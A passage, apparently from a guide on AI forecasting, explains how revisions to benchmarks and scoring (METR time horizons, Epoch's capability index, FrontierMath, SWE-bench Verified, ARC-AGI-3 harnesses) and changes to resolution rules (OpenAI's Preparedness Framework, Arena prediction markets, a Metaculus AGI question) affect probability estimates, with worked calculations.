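0.5 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 40%.

Someone else could defend 30% or 50%, but the choice matters much less for a deadline at the end of 2027. The line alone reaches 184 by then, so the forecast is 82% even if none of the surplus lasts.

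### The forecast of 169 for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra forecast the same index in Planned Obsolescence, as part of her predictions for 2026. The top score was then 154, and the index had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year. Her median for 31 December 2026 was 169, almost exactly what a year of growth at that rate would give.

The forecast still looked excellent on 8 November, when the record in Epoch's new edition was 169, but the record rose to 174 the next day. If the spread for six months is 3 points, the spread for a year is about 4.2, and a record 5 or more points above the median should happen about 12% of the time. A miss of this size therefore doesn't suggest that extrapolating the trend was a mistake. The miss could still grow, because companies had seven weeks left to release a better model.

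Cotra gave ranges for several other quantities but only a median for the index. That median gives a 50% chance of reaching 169 but no probability for 165 or 175. Epoch's trend line gives nearly the same central value, 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4, which includes 174. To construct the interval, Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of its data and added the typical scatter of models around each line. The interval therefore covers both uncertainty about the trend and random variation among individual releases.

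Cotra also translated her forecast into a score on a single benchmark. An index value of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. She guessed that the actual score would be closer to 80%, because she expected progress to slow near the top.

### From release date to general ability to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues tested this kind of translation systematically. Their two-step method first fits a straight line from release date to a measure of general ability, using only models that were the best when released. It then fits an S-shaped curve from general ability to the score on a particular benchmark, using all the models. The second step can use many more data points because a mediocre model is as informative about the shape of the curve as a leading one.

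They tried two measures of general ability, the Chatbot Arena Elo and PC-1. PC-1 is the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variance between models, about 80% in earlier research. For comparison, they also predicted scores without the middle step, and used training compute in place of the release date.

The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean square error for the leading models, in percentage points.

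| Starting from | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The middle step helped when the method started from release dates, but when it started from compute, going through Elo made the errors much worse. PC-1 performed best, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo for their forecasts because almost every public frontier model had a rating. They warn that some test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

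In early 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, while models in their own simple harness would solve 54%. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives 85% and 55%.) They expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and models in the simple harness to reach it in January 2028. The choice of harness thus changed the expected date by almost two years, so anyone using the forecast for a real question would first have to check which results count under that question's criteria.

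The 87% forecast can also be used to estimate the chance of reaching a threshold. If the backtest error of 9.5 points applied, the chance of scoring at least 90% by January 2026 would be 1 − Φ(3/9.5) = 38%, but the same calculation gives a 9% chance of a score above 100%. Working in log-odds rules out scores above 100%. The forecast is then 1.90, the threshold is 2.20 and the error is about 0.84, which gives a 36% chance of reaching 90%. Both calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because the forecast covered a longer period than the backtests.

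Almost all the models in the data got their ability from larger initial training runs. OpenAI had just begun to sell models that performed better by reasoning for longer. Pimpale and colleagues cautioned that this could make even their higher forecast too low, a risk that no backtest on the older models could have measured.

### What would make the whole calculation wrong

Steinhardt (2024), in *Turning Considerations into Probabilities*, separates errors in a forecast's numbers from errors in its structure. His example is a question from 21 December 2021 about when the seven-day average of COVID hospitalisations in the United Kingdom would peak. He started with about 200,000 cases, assumed a total of 6.7 million, and had cases doubling every 2.4 days, which put the peak in cases 10 days away. He then added 9 days for the lag between cases and hospitalisations and 3 for the lag in the seven-day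 average, which gave 12 January.

If the total number of cases is off by a factor of two, the answer moves by one doubling time, or 2.4 days. A one-day error in the doubling time moves it by 4.1 days, and a one-day error in either delay moves it by one day. Steinhardt combined these numerical errors into a 70% interval from 8 to 17 January.

He then asked what could make the estimate totally wrong, and gave each possibility a probability and an effect.

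| Possibility | Chance | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cases keep rising until the population reaches herd immunity | 15% | 5 days later |
| Cases double every 1.5 days | 15% | 4 days earlier |
| People adjust their behaviour and the peak drags on | 10% | 12 days later |

On average, these add 0.15 × 5 − 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 12 = 1.35 days. Steinhardt's final median was 13 January, one day later than his first estimate. The range changed more than the median. He gave a 25% chance to 7 January or earlier and 25% to 18 January or later, which left 50% for 8 to 17 January, down from 70% based on the numbers alone.

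Steinhardt later reported that none of the structural problems showed up. His estimate of cases had been close, but for the wrong reason. He had expected pressure on hospitals to stop the wave at about 70,000 patients, but the number of patients peaked near 20,000 because the new variant was much less deadly. The forecaster Misha Yagudin commented that Steinhardt's account leaves out the core step of understanding how the process works before looking for such considerations.

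For Epoch's index, two structural possibilities stand out. AI systems might speed up AI research so much that the old trend no longer applies, or companies might keep their strongest models from the public. With invented chances of 10% each, the forecast for 11 May 2027 becomes:

| Case | Chance | Record of at least 180 | Record of at least 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation holds | 80% | 40% | 5% |
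| Progress speeds up sharply | 10% | 85% | 50% |
| Companies hold back their best models | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 41% | 9% |

At 180, the two possibilities nearly cancel, so ignoring both would barely change the estimate. At 185, they nearly double the probability, and more than half of the resulting probability comes from a case the original calculation left out.

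## When the benchmark or its scores are revised

Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra rose by three points between editions of its index, although the model had not changed. A change of that size can decide a forecasting question even if no new model is released. Economists have more experience with such revisions than AI forecasters do, because governments publish growth figures before they have all the data.

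### Vintages

A vintage is the version of a dataset as it stood on a given date. The figure for one quarter of US gross national product (GNP), the total output of the country's residents, can have half a dozen vintages or more. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, followed the estimates for 1976 to 1982. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles GNP, made its first estimate about 15 days before a quarter ended and three more about 15, 45 and 75 days after. Every July it revised its estimates for the previous three years, and about every five years it overhauled the whole series.

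The revisions to annual growth after inflation were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter ended and the final figure. When the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2%. Anyone forecasting whether growth would reach 2% therefore had to know which estimate would be used to settle the question.

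Mankiw and Shapiro compared only GNP figures built on the same definitions, which left out changes in what GNP means. If the agency had started to count housework, for example, that would have been a definitional change.

### News and noise

There are two ways to think about an early figure. It may already be the best forecast that anyone could make from the data available, in which case only new data can change it. Mankiw and Shapiro call such a revision news. Or the early figure may equal the final one plus a measurement error, and the revision removes the error, which they call noise:

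news: final = early + n, where n is unrelated to the early figure;

noise: early = final + e, where e is unrelated to the final figure.

If revisions are news, the best guess for the final figure is the early one. If they are noise, the forecaster should expect an unusually high early figure to fall, just as a lucky top score falls on a rerun. Suppose the early estimate shows growth of 5%. Early estimates averaged 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Under noise, the share of their variance that reflects real differences is 1 − 2.2²/4.0² = 0.70, and the expected final figure is

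2 + 0.70 × (5 − 2) = 4.1%.

The chance that the final figure is at least 4.5% is then 41%, compared with 59% if revisions are news.

If revisions add news, the final figures should have a standard deviation of √(4.0² + 2.2²) = 4.6 points, whereas if they remove noise, it should be √(4.0² − 2.2²) = 3.3. The actual value was 4.6, which fits the news account. Mankiw and Shapiro also found that neither interest rates nor stock returns helped to predict the revisions, though they had only 28 quarters to test.

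By contrast, early figures for the US money supply behaved like the true figure plus noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest this is because staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis meet to adjust the GNP estimates before releasing them, whereas the Federal Reserve, which also controls the money supply, may be reluctant to use judgement in its figures.

Most benchmark scores are probably more like money supply figures, because maintainers usually publish the percentage from the run without adjusting it for likely errors. Corrections will therefore probably lower record scores more often than they raise them, unless the known errors hold scores down, as when tests reject correct answers.

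### METR's new tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original time-horizon tasks with a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. The changed and removed tasks had mostly been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The table shows how some models' time horizons changed, in minutes.

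| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The 29 January revision raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes without any change to the model. That could have changed how a question about a five-hour horizon resolved.

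The revisions lowered the weak models' horizons and raised the strong models', which fits neither of Mankiw and Shapiro's accounts. Removing noise would have pulled the horizons together, and revisions due to news would have been unrelated to the old values. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the horizon now measures a slightly different quantity. The change is therefore partly definitional, and statistical work on the old scores would not have predicted it.

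The revision changed forecasts more than current values. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Extending the trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 49 hours with the old figures and about 92 hours with the new ones.

Most of the difference between METR's old doubling time of seven months and its faster new estimates comes from measuring a more recent period. The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019, and the revision hardly changed it. Restricting the old data to models since 2024 already shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109, and the revision shortened it by only another 20 days. Some readers still took the revision as evidence of faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the release, calls the faster estimates the release's most relevant news and contrasts them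 with the seven-month figure.

METR could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Its tracker offers both the old and new estimates. In a copy from August 2026, the FAQ still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, although the new estimate is 3 hours 34 minutes. A question that says only "according to METR" could therefore resolve using either value.

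### METR's correction of March 2026

On 3 March, METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. Its procedure had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat (METR, 2026). For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For a weak model, it tended to be too short. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

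This was a noise revision, at least in its effect, because it moved the extremes towards the middle. A forecaster who knew about the penalty could have predicted the revision's direction.

With so few long tasks, the horizon is sensitive to such choices. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

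### Corrected problems and corrected scores

When maintainers remove faulty tasks, the effect on a model's score depends on which tasks it had passed. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The revision addressed errors in 42% of all problems and left 43 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group.

Suppose a model solved 40 of the 50 original problems, or 80%. If it failed all seven removed problems, its score rises to 40/43, or 93%. If it solved all seven, its score falls to 33/43, or 77%. Corrected answers to the remaining problems could change the score further. A forecaster can narrow this range with the results for each problem, but not with the overall percentage alone.

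A revision can also change the leader. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. In the March 2026 version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best launch score, at 0.37%. In the April version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best, at 0.50%. This revision would change the answer to a question about which company led at launch, but it would hardly matter to a question about reaching 10%.

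### Why old scores on Epoch's index move

Epoch estimates all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a model whose ability on the raw scale is a has an index of

150 + 20 × (a − a of GPT-5)/(a of GPT-5 − a of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

Suppose new data shrink the estimated gap between the two fixed models by 5% and change nothing else. A model at 174 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is fixed at 150, so its score becomes 150 + 24/0.95 = 175.3. A model at 142 moves by only 0.4 points, and the fixed models' scores can't change. This kind of revision most affects the models furthest from the fixed pair, which include every new record holder.

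Epoch AI's published scores are consistent with this, though changes in method and data may also have contributed. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one Epoch table and 142.7 in a later one, a much smaller change than Astra's three points.

Re-estimation also affects the forecast that some model will score at least 180 by 11 May 2027. The past gains in Epoch's September table all come from one edition, so their spread leaves out changes between editions. Adding a re-estimation error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points raises the forecast's total standard deviation from 3 points to 3.4. If the whole surplus over the trend lasts, this lowers the chance of reaching 180 from 63% to 62% and raises the chance of reaching 185 from 9% to 12%. A revision in a predictable direction has a larger effect. If the next edition is likely to raise the top models' scores by one point, the chance of reaching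 180 rises from 63% to 75%.

### SWE-bench Verified and retirement

Sometimes a benchmark's maintainers or main users abandon it instead of correcting it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each with tests that check whether a solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions.

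That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. If those 82 problems' tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, which is below the 90% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast the best systems would reach around March 2026.

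OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model can score higher by reproducing memorized solutions to problems it could not otherwise solve. It may even pass a faulty test if it has memorized the exact details the test requires.

Faulty tests lower a score and familiar problems raise it, so a score can look believable even when a benchmark has both. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 80%, repairing the tests adds 8 points, and replacing the familiar problems subtracts 12, for a corrected score of 76%. If the faulty tests had the larger effect, the corrected score would be above 80%. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of which error is larger to predict whether a revision will raise or lower the score.

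OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026. Retiring a benchmark leaves the old scores in place but makes new ones less likely. If a company has a 32% chance of releasing a model that would reach the threshold in time, and a 50% chance of still testing its models on the benchmark, that company contributes 16% to the forecast.

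A replacement benchmark named in advance can have the same problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems, but later withdrew that recommendation too.

### Revisions in late 2026

METR changed its tasks again on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update. The longer tasks make readings above 16 hours more meaningful but also make the new horizons harder to compare with the old ones.

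The results also depend on which kinds of task METR counts. Newsroom America reports that in one of the new exercises, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If METR gave tasks like these more weight in its main figure, the horizon could fall while the models' programming kept improving.

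Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmark results into an Intelligence Index, moved to version 4.3 in September. The top score at the end of that month was 58. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI was quoting scores on version 5.0.1 by late November, with several models tied at 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 higher in its strongest setting. Without scores for the same model on both versions, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better models.

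Outside researchers have suggested other ways to calculate METR's horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them for 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian allowed the rate of increase to vary, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better. METR need not adopt this method, but its better predictions make it a plausible source of the next revision.

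### Pricing a revision

How much a possible revision matters to the forecast depends on its chance of arriving before the deadline, its size and direction, and which version of the benchmark or its scores is used to resolve the question. If the question resolves on the score as it stands at the deadline, the chance of a revision by then, r, enters the forecast in the same way as the chance of a rival's release.

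Suppose a model has a published horizon of 18 hours, the threshold is 16 hours, and there is a 25% chance of a revision that cuts all horizons by 20%. The revision would lower this model's horizon to 14.4 hours. If the question resolves on the latest published value and no other model could reach the threshold, the forecast is 75%. If it resolves on the first published value, the revision can't affect it, and the forecast is 100%.

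A first-published rule gives less protection if the score hasn't been published yet. Suppose METR will publish the model's result halfway through the window. With a constant hazard, the chance of no revision by then is 0.75^(1/2) = 87%. In the other 13% of cases, the first published value is already the lower, revised one.

| Rule and situation | Forecast |
|---|---|
| First published value, already out | 100% |
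| First published value, due halfway through the window | 87% |
| Value at the deadline | 75% |

If the question asks about any model, a new one could make the answer yes despite the cut. A model with at least 20 hours on the current version would still have at least 16 hours after the cut. If there is a 50% chance that such a model will arrive, the forecast on the deadline value rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5%.

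The benchmark's own history is the best basis for estimating r. METR introduced the horizon in March 2025 and made major changes in January, March and November 2026, or three in about 20 months. At that rate, the chance of another within two months is 1 − exp(−0.3) = 26%. Three changes is a small sample, and they were unevenly spaced. The March correction came 33 days after the new tasks, which suggests the risk may be higher just after a new version, while people are still checking it. The risk should also rise as models approach the limit of the existing tasks.

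To consider the size of a revision, the forecaster can start from the break-even point of 1 − 16/18 = 11%. Any larger cut takes the model below the threshold. METR calculated how several reasonable changes would affect recent models, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6. The last row comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

| Possible change | Effect on the 50% horizon | 18 hours becomes |
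|---|---|---|
| Cap all human times at 8 hours | −10% to −15% | 15.3 to 16.2 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | about −30%, possibly 0 to −60% | 12.6 hours, possibly 7.2 to 18 |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | up to −35% | as little as 11.7 hours |
| Use only private tasks | −40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.8 hours |
| Count failed human attempts | +28% to +47% | 23.0 to 26.5 hours |

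Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizon. One reason is that the human times are noisy, so the longest ones tend to be overestimates. But METR uses only the successful human attempts when it has them, and ErnestScribbler's analysis shows that counting the failures would raise the horizon. The 40% cut is unusual, since most models' horizons change by no more than 5% to 10% when METR leaves out the public tasks.

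Someone who thinks a revision has a 60% chance of cutting the horizon by more than 11% should therefore lower the forecast by 15 percentage points (0.25 × 0.6), to 85%. This treats the size of the revision as uncertain, whereas the earlier forecast of 75% assumed a cut of exactly 20%.

Revisions may affect questions about the rate of progress less than questions about its level. ErnestScribbler's variations, which treated the human times differently but kept the same tasks, never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But when METR changed the tasks themselves in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell 21%, from 165 days to 131.

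An upward revision can also produce a Yes. If the best model has a horizon of 14 hours, a 15% increase raises it to 16.1 hours. If there is a 25% chance of a revision before the deadline, and a 50% chance that the revision raises the horizon by at least 15%, a by-date question that accepts any published version has a 12.5% chance of resolving Yes without a new model.

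## When the definition or the resolution rule changes

After revising a benchmark, its maintainers still publish a figure to compare with the threshold. But if an organisation drops or redefines the category a question refers to, the question may have no answer or two different answers.

### The persuasion question

In late 2024, OpenAI used an internal procedure called the Preparedness Framework to judge whether its models could cause severe harm. It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four risk categories, before any safeguards. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the coming year. One question was whether OpenAI would report a score of High or above by the end of 2025 for persuasion, the risk that a model could change what people believe or do. The median forecast was 40%, according to Epoch AI.

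On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The new framework dropped persuasion, so models could no longer receive a persuasion score, however persuasive they were. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

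The rewrite also affected the survey's three other questions about the framework. OpenAI split the old CBRN category, keeping biological and chemical risks as a tracked category and moving nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. It also abolished the Low and Medium levels. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* how they planned to settle each question, and one of the four plans later changed.

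| Category | Level needed for Yes | Median forecast | Position in May 2025 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| CBRN | High | 30% | Ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Ambiguous | No answer |

The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had clear answers because OpenAI's models reached Medium in both categories before April and the organisers treated both as by-date questions. Both questions were about what OpenAI would have reported "as of December 31st 2025", which could also describe a snapshot question. On that reading, the answer would have been unclear, because OpenAI no longer used a Medium level by December.

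For CBRN, Epoch AI goes back to the old definition of High, which included giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and concludes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met it. This is a reasonable way to resolve the question, but nobody reading the May announcement would have expected it. A forecaster who had said 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 on a question that was supposed to go unscored.

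Metaculus had its own copies of the four questions and resolved the cybersecurity and autonomy ones Yes. In July 2026, almost seven months after the deadline, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* still showed the CBRN question as unresolved, with a 10% chance, although the survey had resolved the same wording Yes. The persuasion question was also unresolved, at 15%.

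### Forecasting a question that may not resolve

As with a benchmark that may be retired, the best forecast for a question that may be annulled is the chance of Yes if it resolves:

forecast = P(Yes and the question resolves) / P(the question resolves).

Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster thought OpenAI had a 40% chance of reporting High for persuasion if it kept the category, and a 20% chance of removing the category before any such report. If the two events are unrelated, the forecast is still 0.32/0.80 = 40%, so the forecaster can ignore the possible removal.

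The forecast changes if the removal is related to the answer. Imagine that a company is more likely to drop a category when its models are close to the High level. Say the chance of removal is 35% in the cases where a model would have reached High and 10% in the others, which still averages 20%. Then

P(Yes and resolves) = 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26;

P(No and resolves) = 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54;

forecast = 0.26/(0.26 + 0.54) = 32.5%.

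This link is invented, and OpenAI's announcement gives no sign of one. But it shows that the forecast with the best expected score can differ from the probability people care about. Someone worried about persuasive AI wants to know the 40% probability, but a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering 32.5%. If the question instead resolves No when the category is removed, the best forecast is 26%.

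The chance of annulment also depends on who resolves the question. The expert who checked a sample for Bosse and colleagues annulled 3% of it, but their automated resolver annulled only 5 of all 1,499 questions (0.3%). Its Gemini agents annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. If a resolver rarely annuls questions, the forecaster has to estimate which answer it will give in doubtful cases.

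Questions that rely on one company's internal categories are probably riskier than average. A single rewrite left one of the survey's four framework questions without an answer and put another in doubt.

### Three sets of rules for one leaderboard

A question's rules can also give different answers while the measure stays the same. Polymarket, a prediction market, has run many markets on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. The table compares the rules in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* with two other sets that Accrue, a site that lists prediction markets, reproduces. These are Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* and Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*

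| Rule | Best company, June 2026 | Top company, December 2025 | Score thresholds, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Rank | Score | Score |
| Style control | Off | On | Off |
| When | Noon on 30 June | Noon on 31 December | Any time up to the end of 31 December |
| Ties | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order | Alphabetical order | Not relevant |
| Leaderboard gone for good | Another source | Another source | No |

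Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers, which can sway voters. The December rules describe it as the leaderboard's default setting, so a trader who just reads the top line of the page could be looking at the wrong table for the other two markets. Suppose a company leads by 5 points with style control on and trails by 5 with it off, and the change in the gap before the check has a standard deviation of 10 points. The company's chance of winning is Φ(0.5) = 69% with style control on and 31% with it off.

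The choice between rank and score probably matters less. If the leaderboard places one model below another only when the other's score is clearly higher, the top scorer always ranks first, alone or tied. The June rules break ties by score, so the top scorer wins either way.

Breaking ties alphabetically has a small effect. If two companies are equally likely to lead, the gap between them has the same standard deviation of 10 points, and the table shows whole numbers, they will tie about 4% of the time. Under the December rules, the company whose name comes first alphabetically then has a 52% chance of winning, and the other has 48%.

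The two company markets are snapshot questions, so a model that joins the leaderboard on the morning of 30 June can determine the outcome of the June market. The score markets are by-date questions about a rating that can fall, so the relevant probability is that the rating reaches the threshold at any time before the deadline, even if it drops afterwards.

The rules also differ if the leaderboard closes permanently. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 40% chance to some model reaching 1,550 while the leaderboard is running, and a 5% chance to the leaderboard closing for good early in the period. Closure resolves the question to No, so the forecast is 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%. A company market is instead resolved using another source after closure. If a company has a 70% chance on the leaderboard and a 50% chance on the replacement, its forecast is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 69%.

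Accrue's copy, taken after a model had passed 1,500, shows a price of 26.5% for 1,550, 13% for 1,600 and 8.5% for 1,700. These prices imply that if a model reaches 1,600, it has a 65% chance (8.5/13) of reaching 1,700 by the deadline. That seems far too high if scores rise gradually. It would make more sense if traders thought Arena might change its scale and lift every score at once, but only about $5,000 had been traded in the market for 1,700, so its price may be wrong.

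### Two official scores on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000, and the other cost $26,000.

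Both scores are official, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allow results from either harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

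Forecasters had some warning that the choice of harness might matter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The two settings, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, are also the main features of the Provider Adapter.

Consider a question on whether any AI system will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 March 2027. It names ARC Prize as the resolution source but doesn't mention a harness. Suppose no system has beaten Astra's score on the Standard harness. The chances below are invented.

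| How the resolver reads the rule | Chance of this reading | P(Yes) under it |
|---|---|---|
| Any score that ARC Prize publishes | 60% | 100% |
| Standard harness only | 30% | 20% |
| Too ambiguous, so the question is void | 10% | Not scored |

The forecast is (0.60 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.20)/0.90 = 73%. The ambiguity matters because the 90% threshold lies between Astra's two scores. If the threshold were 60%, Astra would have passed it on both harnesses and the forecast would be close to 100%.

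The forecaster could also ask the question's author which harness counts. If the author answers, the forecast moves to 100% or 20%, depending on the answer. Assuming the question isn't annulled, the answer cuts the expected Brier score from 0.196 (0.733 × 0.267) to 0.053 (one-third of 0.2 × 0.8). An hour of research on future models would rarely improve the forecast as much.

Questions about whether OpenAI has built AGI are harder to clarify in this way. TNW's title suggests that the 99.9% figure became part of that debate. Someone who thinks a high ARC-AGI-3 score is evidence of AGI would still have to choose between the two results.

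### The "weakly general AI" question

A long-running Metaculus question uses a list of four tests as its criteria for general intelligence. Its title was originally *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and later changed to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The newer title is more modest and so describes the criteria better. To count, a single unified software system must pass all four tests.

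| Test | Can anyone still run it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | The contest last ran in 2019, but somebody else could hold a similar test |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Yes, though models may have seen the public puzzles in training |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Anyone can set an old exam, but outsiders usually can't check the training data |
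| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Yes, with an emulator |

The SAT test is the main problem because companies train their models on much of the public web, which contains many old exams. A model that could easily answer every SAT question might therefore still fail the condition on training data. On a strict reading, the Metaculus question may stay open until somebody builds and documents a suitable system trained on carefully filtered data. On a loose reading, the training-data condition hardly matters, but one system must still pass the other tests. A forecaster needs to estimate a date for each reading and judge which one Metaculus will adopt.

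Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecasters' median date moved from April 2027 to August 2028. Most or all of this shift could come from time passing without the question resolving Yes, rather than from forecasters becoming less optimistic about AI. In a copy from 31 August 2025, Metaculus shows a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030.

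By 26 July 2026, about 36% of that probability lay in the past, if it was spread evenly between the quartiles. With those dates ruled out, the new median is the date that splits the remaining 64% in half:

0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68.

In the August forecast, the chance reached 68% in about July 2029. Time alone should therefore have moved the median about 27 months later, but it moved by only 16. Forecasters had come to expect the milestone sooner than their August forecast implied. This calculation is rough because the group of forecasters changed over the year and some may not have updated old predictions. They may also have changed their minds about how strictly Metaculus would apply the criteria, which these figures can't show.

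The choice of starting date also exaggerates the shift. The Metaculus median was October 2027 in February 2025, so the later April 2027 median was a temporary low. In the 17 months from February 2025 to July 2026, the median moved by only ten months.

### What platforms do with a doubtful case

In February 2026, about $57 million in trading depended on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. She danced and mouthed lyrics in the background of another artist's show, without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, two prediction markets settled the question differently. Polymarket decided she had performed. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung, so Kalshi used a clause that gave it discretion in ambiguous cases. It paid both sides at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. One trader who had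 bet on Yes filed a complaint with the US regulator.

A platform can clarify its rules while a question is open, annul the question, settle it at an intermediate price, or leave the decision to a judge or a vote. Polymarket has sent disputed outcomes to a vote by holders of a crypto token called UMA. The forecast should then be the chance that the voters choose Yes, which can differ from the chance that Yes is correct under the forecaster's own reading of the question.

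Suppose there is a 30% chance of a clear Yes, a 50% chance of a clear No and a 20% chance of something arguable. The best forecast is different under each rule:

| What happens in the arguable cases | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| They count as No | 30% |
| The platform annuls the question | 37.5% |
| Voters or a judge decide, and choose Yes 60% of the time | 42% |
| They count as Yes | 50% |

If the platform may still clarify the rule, the forecast before the clarification is the average of the forecasts under each possible ruling, weighted by how likely each ruling is, as in the ARC-AGI-3 example.

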